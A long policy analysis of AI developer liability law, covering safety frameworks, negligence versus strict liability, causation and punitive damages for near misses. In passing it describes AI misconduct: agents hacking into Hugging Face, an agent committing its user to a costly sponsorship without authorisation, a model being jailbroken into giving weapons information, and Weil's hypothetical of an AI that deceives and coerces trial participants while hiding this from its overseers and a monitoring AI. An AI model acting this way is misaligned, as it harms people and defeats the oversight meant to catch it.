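The American Enterprise Institute, comparing the three laws in October 2026, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Anthropic's August 2024 letter made the same point about prescriptive rules but warned that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It argued that the law should add "harder incentives" such as liability. Anthropic (2025) nevertheless endorsed SB 53, which has no such incentives beyond its fines. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later policy and expects California to need better model evaluation and fuller incident reports.

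### A protocol kept weak on purpose

A developer that can be fined only for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. If the developer in the pump example included the $2 million safeguard in its framework, it would pay $2 million to keep that promise, or a fine of at most $1 million under California's act for breaking it. If it left the safeguard out, it would pay nothing. Illinois's higher fine for repeated violations would make keeping the promise cheaper than breaking it a second time, but leaving the safeguard out would still be cheapest.

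A developer that has already made the promise can withdraw it, because both states let developers change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publication at least lets journalists, customers and employees notice the change. Vague wording is harder to notice. A promise to test "as appropriate" covers a topic the statute requires but is almost impossible to break. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the act.

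SB 1047 addressed each of these tactics. A developer's protocol had to set objective requirements that an outsider could check and be good enough to meet the duty of reasonable care. A weak protocol would also have counted against the developer in court. A legislature that doesn't want to impose a general duty of care could use a simpler remedy from prescriptive regulation, by naming a few tests that every protocol must include and leaving the rest to the developer.

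### The protocol as evidence against its author

Ramakrishnan's worry that test records become evidence for plaintiffs also applies to published protocols. A protocol shows which disasters the company foresaw and which precautions it thought practical, so a company that later skips one of those precautions makes the plaintiff's argument easier. Anthropic's July letter described protocols as recording what companies believe to be "a reasonable standard of care", and a jury might well hold a company to the standard in its own protocol.

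Candid risk reports have the same problem, because plaintiffs can quote them at trial. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, ending in April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). If one of those chats had helped somebody build a weapon, the plaintiffs would have quoted that disclosure. Other developers will have noticed, and their lawyers may advise them to put less in their own reports.

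A legislature that forbade plaintiffs to use protocols as evidence would defeat the purpose of the design, because the water company could no longer show the jury that developer A's plan had no test for malicious software. SB 1047's compromise was better. It let the protocol count as evidence without making it conclusive, so a developer that fell short of a very ambitious promise could still argue that it had taken reasonable care. A good protocol could also help the developer that wrote it.

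The statute also needs a rule for revisions to a safety protocol. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless before it, because companies might otherwise put off the repairs. A statute could treat protocol revisions the same way. OpenAI could then have tightened its testing rules after the Hugging Face incident without giving a plaintiff evidence that the old rules were careless.

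### Compliance as a defence

A complete defence for developers that follow their own protocols would give them a strong incentive to write weak ones. Developer A would owe the water company nothing, because it had done the little its protocol promised. Neither SB 1047 nor the Illinois act gives developers this defence. A legislature might be more tempted by a partial defence, such as making the plaintiff's case harder to prove if the developer had followed its protocol.

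Suppose the developer in the running example has $400 billion in assets and a 60 per cent chance of losing a lawsuit after the $1 trillion disaster. It expects to pay $240 billion if the disaster happens. The $40 million safeguard removes a quarter of the 1-in-1,000 risk, which saves the developer $60 million on average, so it buys the safeguard. Now suppose that following any protocol at all cuts the plaintiff's chance of winning to 30 per cent. The developer then expects to pay $120 billion if the disaster happens. The safeguard saves it only $30 million on average, so the developer doesn't buy it.

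The result changes if the developer gets the defence only when its protocol includes the safeguard.

- Without the safeguard, it has no defence and its expected damages are $240 million.
- With the safeguard, the risk falls to 0.75 in 1,000 and the expected payment to $120 billion, so its expected damages are $90 million. Adding the cost of the safeguard brings the total to $130 million.

The developer is now $110 million better off with the safeguard, compared with $20 million if there were no defence. A conditional defence can therefore strongly encourage developers to take the precautions it requires. But it weakens the incentive to take any others, because a developer that qualifies expects to pay less. It also requires somebody to decide which protocols are good enough.

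### Common practice as the measure of care

Comparing a protocol with other companies' protocols is the easiest way to judge it, but this works badly if all of them are weak. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when the barges sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so they missed weather forecasts that might have sent them into harbour. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand's court held the tugs liable anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

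That rule is especially important in an industry with few leading companies. Suppose none of five frontier developers has bought the $300 million precaution. If common practice determined negligence, each would be safe from a claim as long as the others didn't buy it either. The first to buy it would create evidence against its rivals but gain no legal protection it didn't already have. Under the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury can ignore what the five companies usually do, compare the $300 million cost with the $500 million reduction in expected harm, and find all five careless.

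SB 1047 followed this rule by making the comparison with other developers' protocols relevant but not conclusive. Anthropic's July proposal was less clear, because it measured protocols against "best practices or relevant standards". That could mean the best protocol in the industry, which every developer would then have to match, or the usual one, in which case a weak protocol would pass if most other developers' protocols were just as weak.

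Deferring to common practice in frontier AI would let the likely defendants set their own standard of care, because much of the expertise sits inside a few competing companies. Developers could reply that courts have traditionally deferred to common practice in medicine because jurors know too little to second-guess doctors. Jurors know even less about frontier AI. But medicine has a large profession whose members mostly don't work for the defendant.

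### Who can judge a protocol?

Even specialists find this hard. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, assessed that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

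Their best guess was that the rating was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

In a lawsuit, the developer could quote that review to show that independent experts agreed the risk was low, and the plaintiff could quote it to show that the same experts found the evidence inadequate. The plaintiff's point matters more for a negligence claim, because breach depends on how carefully the developer acted. A developer can assess a model poorly and still release a harmless one, but it may not be so lucky with its next model, which will probably be more capable.

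Experts can also disagree about whether a developer has reached one of its own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI will speed up research, including AI research, in harmful ways. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a framework required extra safeguards at that threshold, METR could judge a developer to be in breach while the developer believed it was complying.

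Outsiders who see only the published documents are in a much worse position. In the October review, after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR far more access. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. That concern may justify keeping the evidence from rivals, but not from a judge, who can order the parties to keep it confidential.

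Illinois's auditors will have some advantages that METR lacked in October. They must be given access to all the materials they reasonably need, they can't have a financial interest in the developer, and their pay can't depend on their findings. However, they will assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements, which don't include having an adequate framework, so Developer A could pass the audit.

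A legislature could also ask auditors whether the protocol is adequate, and let courts see the unredacted report after an accident. The water company would then have an expert assessment written before anyone knew about the worm, which is better evidence than testimony from experts who already know what happened. But if a bad opinion can lead to a court order, auditors will in effect be setting safety standards before any harm occurs, which is what worried Anthropic in 2024. If it can't, a developer may ignore the opinion until it is used as evidence in a lawsuit.

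## Setting the standard of fault and proving causation

If the water company obtains an auditor's report on the developer's protocol, it could win a negligence case with it. Under strict liability the report matters much less, because the company doesn't have to prove fault, and the two sides will argue mostly about whether the model caused the damage.

### What American courts apply now

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that no statute exempts software from tort law. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites, covers only what their users post. The RAND primer *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) applies ordinary tort law both to models that cause large-scale harm and to models that people use to cause it. The result can vary by state.

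Ramakrishnan concludes in his 2026 article that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Product liability may come to apply as well. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over her teenage son's suicide, and held that the chatbot he had been using was a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review that ruling. A Missouri appeals court also decided in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. But in 2023 a California trial court refused to treat social media platforms as products, though it let negligence claims against them continue.

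If a model is a product, a victim can sometimes win just by showing that it was less safe than people would reasonably expect. Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that AI agents are "a product". But product liability covers only products that somebody sells or distributes, so it wouldn't cover a model stolen from the developer's servers or one that the developer used only internally. It would probably not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, which came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had never released.

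Negligence does not have this gap. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a similar case, in which researchers ask a model to write a worm and the worm escapes from their test environment. They thought existing law could plausibly hold the developer liable for failing to contain it. Negligence also covers theft, at least in some states. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that a laboratory storing anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it to kill people, and a court could reason the same way about a model that can help make a weapon.

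A claim that frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity would be less likely to succeed. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* supports such a claim by arguing that some activities stay dangerous however careful everyone is. But the latest *Restatement*, an influential summary of American tort law, excludes any activity in common use, and Ramakrishnan expects many more developers to acquire models with dangerous abilities. Courts also ask whether the danger lies in the activity itself. In 1985 Oregon's Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to a gun manufacturer because the danger came from people misusing the guns.

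These objections are weaker when a developer is testing dangerous agents internally. The models haven't left its possession, few other companies do anything similar, and there is no customer to blame. A victim of such a test could make a respectable, though new, argument for strict liability.

### What a court has to find out

Strict liability is supposed to be easier to administer because nobody has to decide whether the developer was careful. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two tort scholars writing about self-driving cars, feared that arguments over engineering failures would be "needlessly contentious and costly". Ramakrishnan replies that a court can judge a developer without understanding how a neural network works internally, just as it can judge a careless driver without neuroscience. The court can look at the tests, the decision to release, and how often the model has failed.

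If strict liability covers only dangerous abilities, courts also have to decide which abilities are dangerous. That is surely easy for a model that can attack a power grid by itself or one that can spot mistakes in a beginner's code, but harder for one that finds flaws in sophisticated software. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could decide the harder case only by weighing risks against benefits, as it would have done under negligence. This is a good objection to defining strict liability by what a model can do. It is much weaker if the statute lists kinds of harm instead, because a court can usually tell whether someone died or a water system failed.

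### Which precautions a developer buys

The two standards can also lead a developer to buy different precautions. In the running example, a developer under strict liability will buy the $300 million precaution only if it expects to pay at least $600 billion if the disaster happens. The precaution only halves the risk, so the developer would still have to pay if the disaster happened anyway. Under negligence, it would owe nothing in that case, provided the court agreed it had taken reasonable care.

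The table shows the expected costs for a developer that would pay $400 billion if it were liable for the disaster. It assumes that courts know about the $300 million precaution and require it, but don't know about the $40 million safeguard that removes a further quarter of the risk.

| What the developer buys | Its expected cost under strict liability | Its expected cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|
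| Nothing | $400 million | $400 million |
| The $300 million precaution | $500 million | **$300 million** |
| The $40 million safeguard | **$340 million** | $340 million |
| Both | $440 million | $340 million |

The developer buys only the precaution that courts know about under negligence, and only the new safeguard under strict liability. Society gains about the same either way, $200 million under negligence and $210 million under strict liability.

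Strict liability does much better if the developer expects to pay the full $1 trillion. The developer then buys both, for a gain of $410 million, whereas under negligence it still buys only the known precaution. So Weil is right that strict liability gives developers more reason to look for new safeguards, but the advantage is largest when they can pay for the harm.

Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer that couldn't pay for the damage it might cause. The developer has assets of less than $1 trillion and is choosing between two ways of releasing a model. One has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence it has one, because choosing the safer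 release might persuade a jury that it had been careful.

### Whether to release at all

Weil's other main objection to negligence is that courts ask how carefully someone did something, not whether they should have done it. If he runs somebody over in his SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. By the same reasoning, a developer that runs all the standard tests and then releases a model is unlikely to be liable when someone gets round the model's safeguards, even if its engineers expected that to happen.

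Suppose the developer in the running example is considering releasing a minor new version of its model, which would earn it $400 million and bring everyone else $50 million in benefits but carry the same risk as the original release. Even after the developer spends $300 million on the precaution, the expected harm is $500 million, so the release would leave society $350 million worse off. Under negligence, a careful developer would make $100 million, so it would go ahead. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $400 million, so it would cancel the release.

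Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates the reach of negligence law, because a court can hold that releasing a dangerous model was itself careless. He cites a 2014 case in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions.

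He is probably right about a model that encourages a child to commit suicide, but a judge might not let a jury decide whether a company should have released a model that millions of people use safely. Courts sometimes dismiss claims that merely making a product was negligent, because they think other branches of government should decide such questions. A legislature can remove the doubt by stating that reasonable care includes deciding whether to release the model. SB 1047 did this by banning releases that posed an unreasonable risk.

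Strict liability can also stop releases that would do more good than harm, especially if it applies broadly. Ramakrishnan imagines one model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that helps people send emails efficiently, including a criminal who uses it to spread malware. Hardly anyone thinks the developer should pay in either case. Weil's version would avoid much of this problem, because it limits strict liability to harms that arise from what makes the activity abnormally dangerous. But developers would still have to guess where courts would draw that line.

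### Treating a malfunction as evidence

Ramakrishnan proposes a compromise that keeps negligence but makes it easier to prove. If a model does something that would be a serious crime for a person, or clearly fails to behave as safely as people are entitled to expect, that alone should be enough to get the case to a jury. Courts already allow juries to infer negligence when, say, a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, because that doesn't usually happen unless someone has been careless. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful.

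This would help victims of loss of control the most. Hugging Face could point to the break-in itself, and OpenAI would have to explain why its agents were able to do it. The water company would gain less, because a model that a criminal tricked into writing a worm hasn't obviously malfunctioned. Every developer's safeguards sometimes fail.

He also suggests widening the duty of care so that developers must guard against agents doing things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, such as fraud or hacking, even if the victim, like Hugging Face, lost only money. Judges could make both changes without a statute. The American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatement*, has started a project on civil liability for AI. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan is one of the two scholars leading it.

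### When a criminal comes between the developer and the harm

A developer will often argue that the criminal is to blame, not the model. This argument usually fails if the precaution that the developer left out was meant to prevent such crimes. A developer that installs no protection against people writing computer worms can't easily say that a worm was unexpected. Congress could still protect developers, as it did gun manufacturers in 2005, when it barred most suits over crimes committed with their products. Weil thinks AI is different because nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas developers can at least try to make a model that helps engineers and refuses criminals.

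Agents make foreseeability harder to establish. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that neither the developer nor the user can predict which steps an agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Some scholars answer that courts should ask only whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test can establish a duty, but says it doesn't settle how to divide the blame between the developer and the user.

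Yao would use the agent's log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. Logs would be just as useful after a cyberattack. A statute could require developers to keep them for several years, and let the jury infer that any logs a developer deleted would have counted against it.

### Would the precaution have made a difference?

A negligence plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, contributed to the harm. If the developer skipped a test, the water company has to prove that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it. Weil sees this as a strong reason to prefer strict liability, because nobody can trace how one missing test affected a model's behaviour.

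Requiring proof of causation also weakens negligence as a deterrent. The table of precautions assumed that a careless developer would pay for any disaster. If it pays only for the half that the $300 million precaution would have prevented, going without the precaution costs it $200 million on average instead of $400 million. That is less than the price of the precaution, so the developer doesn't buy it. Negligence would then lose its advantage over strict liability for a developer that can't pay in full.

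Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when a defendant has clearly been careless. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain learned that a crew member had fallen overboard and decided not to search, because nobody had seen the man for more than five hours. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court awarded full damages. In a 1998 case, another court held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. A drafter who prefers negligence should write a rule like this into the statute, since the deterrent depends on it.

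### How much did the model add?

Even under strict liability, the water company must show that it probably would not have suffered the loss without the model. When criminals have other sources of help, this rule can let a developer avoid paying for harm its model caused. Suppose 100 criminals try to attack water companies, and each successful attack does $40 million of damage. Without the model 20 attacks would succeed, but with it 35 do, so the model has caused 15 of the 35 successful attacks, or 43 per cent. If nothing distinguishes one attack from another, no victim can show that the model *probably* caused its loss, and the developer pays nothing for $600 million of harm.

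If a better model allowed 50 criminals to succeed, it would have caused 30 of the 50 attacks, or 60 per cent. Every victim could then win, and the developer would owe $2 billion for causing $1.2 billion of harm. A developer therefore faces little liability until its model more than doubles the number of successful attacks, after which it owes more than the harm it caused.

A fairer rule would award each victim a share of their loss equal to the probability that the model caused it. In the first case, each of the 35 victims would receive about $17 million, and the developer would pay the correct total of $600 million. Many American courts already do something similar for patients whose doctors' mistakes reduced their chance of recovery. The probability is hard to estimate, but experiments comparing what novices can do with and without a model would help, and developers already run some of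 these.

Suppose that five developers were equally careless in safeguarding their models. The criminal used one model but could have used any of the others. Each developer could truthfully say that safeguarding its own model better would have made no difference, and if courts accepted this, all five would escape liability because all five were careless. SB 1047 addressed this problem. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, such as from a textbook, but it didn't count other models covered by the bill as alternative sources.

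Sometimes the victim can't tell which model the criminal used. In 1980 California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem with DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who had taken it during pregnancy. The daughters often couldn't identify the manufacturer, so the court let them recover damages from each company in proportion to its market share. Under that rule, a developer with 30 per cent of the market would owe the water company $12 million. But the manufacturers had all sold essentially the same drug, whereas some models refuse dangerous requests far more reliably than others. Dividing the damages by market share would make a careful developer pay for attacks that its model had probably refused to help with.

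### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case for fault and causation. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run and retrain a copy beyond the developer's control.

Attacks that use a downloaded model are harder to trace, so requiring proof of causation can benefit developers who release their models openly, which is the riskier choice. Ramakrishnan points out that a negligence rule partly offsets this, because a jury can find that releasing a model openly without good reason is itself careless. Under strict liability, the developer benefits from the missing evidence and faces no penalty for choosing the riskier release.

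A separate question is who should be liable when someone else modifies a model after release. Suppose a university retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases, does it badly, and a patient dies. Ramakrishnan thinks the university should pay, not the original developer, unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. But if a criminal spends a small sum removing a model's safeguards, the developer should have foreseen it, because researchers have repeatedly shown how easy this is. Under a good rule, liability would depend on whether the modification was foreseeable and what it added. If the dangerous ability was in the original model and the criminal only unlocked it, the developer has a weak excuse.

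Strict liability could deter open release almost as effectively as a ban, because a developer that gives its model away earns little from it directly, even if others benefit greatly. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Outside researchers also need the weights for some kinds of safety research. Suppose an open release is worth $20 million to the developer and $500 million to everyone else, and would do $100 million of expected harm even after reasonable care. Society would gain $420 million from the release, but a strictly liable developer would lose $80 million, so it would keep the model closed.

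Under negligence, the developer could release the model openly if a jury would agree that the benefits justified the risk. The jury might disagree if the developer could have provided most of those benefits by hosting the model itself. Liability would fall most heavily on the developer of the first open model with a new dangerous ability, because once a comparable model is legitimately available, a later one adds little risk and its developer has a good defence on causation. So negligence would probably delay the release of the most dangerous open models without ending open release in general.

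Foreign developers are a more serious problem because victims may be unable to collect damages from them. The British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Bills that take a side

Liability was one of the main subjects of the Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing on 30 September 2026. Hawley, who chaired it, summarised his position as "if you break it, you pay for it". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he wants developers to face product-liability standards. But the other Republicans on the panel mostly stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At the White House the day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments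 that President Trump called "morally binding".

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state tort law could already hold developers accountable, and that hacking laws fit AI agents badly because they require proof of a person's intent. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, Liu reports. Mackenzie Arnold had made a similar recommendation in an earlier statement to the Senate, for attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Arnold also suggested either strict liability for malicious use of stolen or open-source models, or a duty to keep model weights secure.

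By 1 October Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the liability would be both civil and criminal. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out the terms. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

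This is a negligence standard, despite Hawley's slogan, because a developer with reasonable safeguards could cause harm without having to pay for it. It would still make cases like Hugging Face's easier to win. OpenAI knew its agents could hack, since it was testing how well they did so, and the dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill's criminal penalties are harder to defend. Murphy said executives could go to prison, and "should have known" is a low standard for imprisoning someone.

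Other bills would change the rules for private lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue developers in federal court under product-liability principles. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties would include the water company, which was never a customer. A bill introduced in Rhode Island's Senate in 2025 would have gone further by making developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the model.

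| Proposal | Must the victim prove carelessness? | Would it cover the ruined pumps? | Would it cover the Hugging Face break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Yes | Perhaps, if an agent did the hacking | Yes, if OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonable |
| AI LEAD Act | Not always, on ordinary product-liability principles | Only if the model was defective | Doubtful, since OpenAI hadn't released the main model |
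| Ohm's testimony | No | Probably, if an agent carried out the attack | Probably not |
| Arnold's statement | No | Yes, as an attack on critical infrastructure | Probably not |

The incident that prompted the hearing would probably fall outside Ohm's proposal, because it injured nobody and Hugging Face isn't obviously critical infrastructure. That limit is reasonable if ordinary negligence covers the rest. Strict liability would then apply to the worst and most easily identified harms, and developers wouldn't have to pay for every misuse of a useful model. But these are also the harms that developers are least able to pay for, and strict liability on its own works worst when developers can't pay.

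### Europe chose product liability

The European Union considered both approaches and kept one. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have still required proof of fault but made it easier to establish. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) interprets both that proposal and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as responses to the difficulty people harmed by AI have in getting the evidence they need.

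The revised directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or its causal link to the harm once the victim shows that it is likely.

But the directive compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for work. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Someone who fell ill because the pumps failed might be able to claim under the directive, but the water company could not. It would have to sue under national negligence law, without the help the abandoned directive would have given.

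## Harms too large to pay: punitive damages for near misses

Easier proof helps victims only up to the amount that the defendant can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. He will treat the accident as if it did only $30,000 of harm, because he can't lose more than he has. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Companies can be judgment-proof too. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

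In the running example, a developer with $60 billion in assets expects to lose $60 million from a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The $300 million precaution would halve that chance, which is worth $500 million to society but only $30 million to the developer, so the developer declines. It also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller. A safeguard that limited the damage to $100 billion would save society $900 million on average, but the developer would still lose all its assets in a disaster.

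Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence, because a company that takes proper care isn't liable. If negligence law made a careless developer pay for any disaster, the developer would buy the precaution if it had at least $300 billion in assets, half of what it would need under strict liability. A developer with $60 billion wouldn't buy it under either rule.

Besides compulsory insurance and safety regulation, Shavell suggests making parent companies liable for harm their subsidiaries cause. This could matter for AI, since a rich company might otherwise release its riskiest models through a subsidiary with very little money. He also considers requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this would exclude some companies that could easily pay for the *expected* harm. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money left to lose, but they are costly to impose.

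### How much could a leading developer pay?

Anthropic's filing for a share offering in October 2026 shows one developer's finances in unusual detail. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments and expected to raise about $100 billion more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the money on hand at $131 billion. With the new money, Anthropic would have a little over $200 billion, about a fifth of the harm in the running example.

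Victims might not get all of that. Tully counts about $441 billion in computing contracts that Anthropic can't cancel, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If a $1 trillion judgment bankrupted a developer with $200 billion, its suppliers might claim $441 billion too. If everyone were then paid the same share of their claims, the victims would get about $139 billion, or 14 cents on the dollar. The suppliers would probably claim less in practice, because they could sell the computing power to somebody else.

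But the owners of a leading developer could also lose the company itself, which Tully reports is expected to be valued at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Halving a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $2 trillion is worth $1 billion to them, so they should be willing to pay for the $300 million precaution. For a company this valuable, the judgment-proof problem matters mainly in larger disasters. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the harm is $10 trillion, so halving a 1-in-1,000 chance of it is worth $5 billion to society but only $1 billion to the owners.

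Even a company wealthy enough to pay damages may escape liability if a catastrophe leaves no court to sue in. Nobody can sue over human extinction, and Weil points out that a smaller catastrophe could also leave the legal system unable to function. He raises this objection to Anthropic's 2024 proposal to hold developers liable after an actual catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

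### Weil's remedy

Weil would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. In his main example, a company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from its human overseers and from a less capable but more trusted AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue.

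Each of the 100 participants has suffered $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would therefore add that amount in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for one plaintiff's share, S:

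S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm that nobody could collect damages for, here $2 billion.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, here $100,000.
- CT is the total expected harm that courts *could* compensate, here $10 million.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
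- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable injuries.

In the clinical trial, every injury has the same link to the larger risk, so EP ÷ EA is 1 and the formula gives $20 million per participant. If the system had instead deceived only 50 of the participants, with an EP of 1, and harmed the other 50 through an ordinary dosing error, with an EP of 0.2, the average would be 0.6. Each deceived participant would receive about $33 million in punitive damages, and each of the others about $7 million. The total would still be $2 billion, but most of it would go to the people whose injuries are most closely linked to the larger risk.

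The jury would have to estimate N as it stood when the company decided to train or deploy the system, using what the company knew or should have known. The accident can't raise that estimate, because nobody knew then that it would happen, but it can help experts choose which routes to catastrophe to investigate. For each route, Weil suggests testing whether the system could follow it and how likely it would be to do so. Adding up the expected harm from these routes gives a lower bound on N, since the experts may have missed some.

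### Paying for a case that may never arise

In the clinical-trial example, a $2 billion award would be too small if the developer has to pay it only when a near miss happens. With a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to match that cost.

Weil's formula may already allow for this, depending on how a court reads CT. He defines it as *expected* compensable harm, so a 10 per cent chance of a $10 million accident makes CT $1 million and the total award $20 billion. But he later describes estimating CT as working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done, which makes CT $10 million and brings the award back to $2 billion. A statute that adopts his formula should specify expected harm, or the deterrent will be too weak whenever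 a near miss is unlikely.

Shavell's 2008 survey describes the same multiplier, dividing by the chance of a case, for harm whose victims seldom recover damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) base their theory of punitive damages on it in *Punitive Damages*. They argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the person who did the harm had a significant chance of escaping liability for it. Weil goes further, because he would have courts award them for harm that hasn't happened to anyone.

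Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that scholars have often treated escaping a lawsuit and being unable to pay as the same problem, and they propose keeping the two apart. The distinction matters for Weil's remedy, which deals with insolvency by charging the developer for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident happens. The damages must then be multiplied to account for the chance that no such accident happens, and a large enough multiplier would make the developer insolvent again.

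The table applies the remedy to the developer with $60 billion in assets. The developer's release carries $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm, which the $300 million precaution would cut to $500 million. The savings include the $30 million of ordinary liability. The precaution doesn't change the chance of a near miss.

| Chance of a near-miss lawsuit | Does the court divide by that chance? | Punitive award without the precaution | What the precaution saves the developer, on average | Does it buy the precaution? |
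|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Makes no difference | $1 billion | $530 million | Yes |
| 10 per cent | No | $1 billion | $80 million | No |
| 10 per cent | Yes | $10 billion | $530 million | Yes |
| 1 per cent | Yes | $100 billion, of which it can pay $60 billion | $130 million | No |

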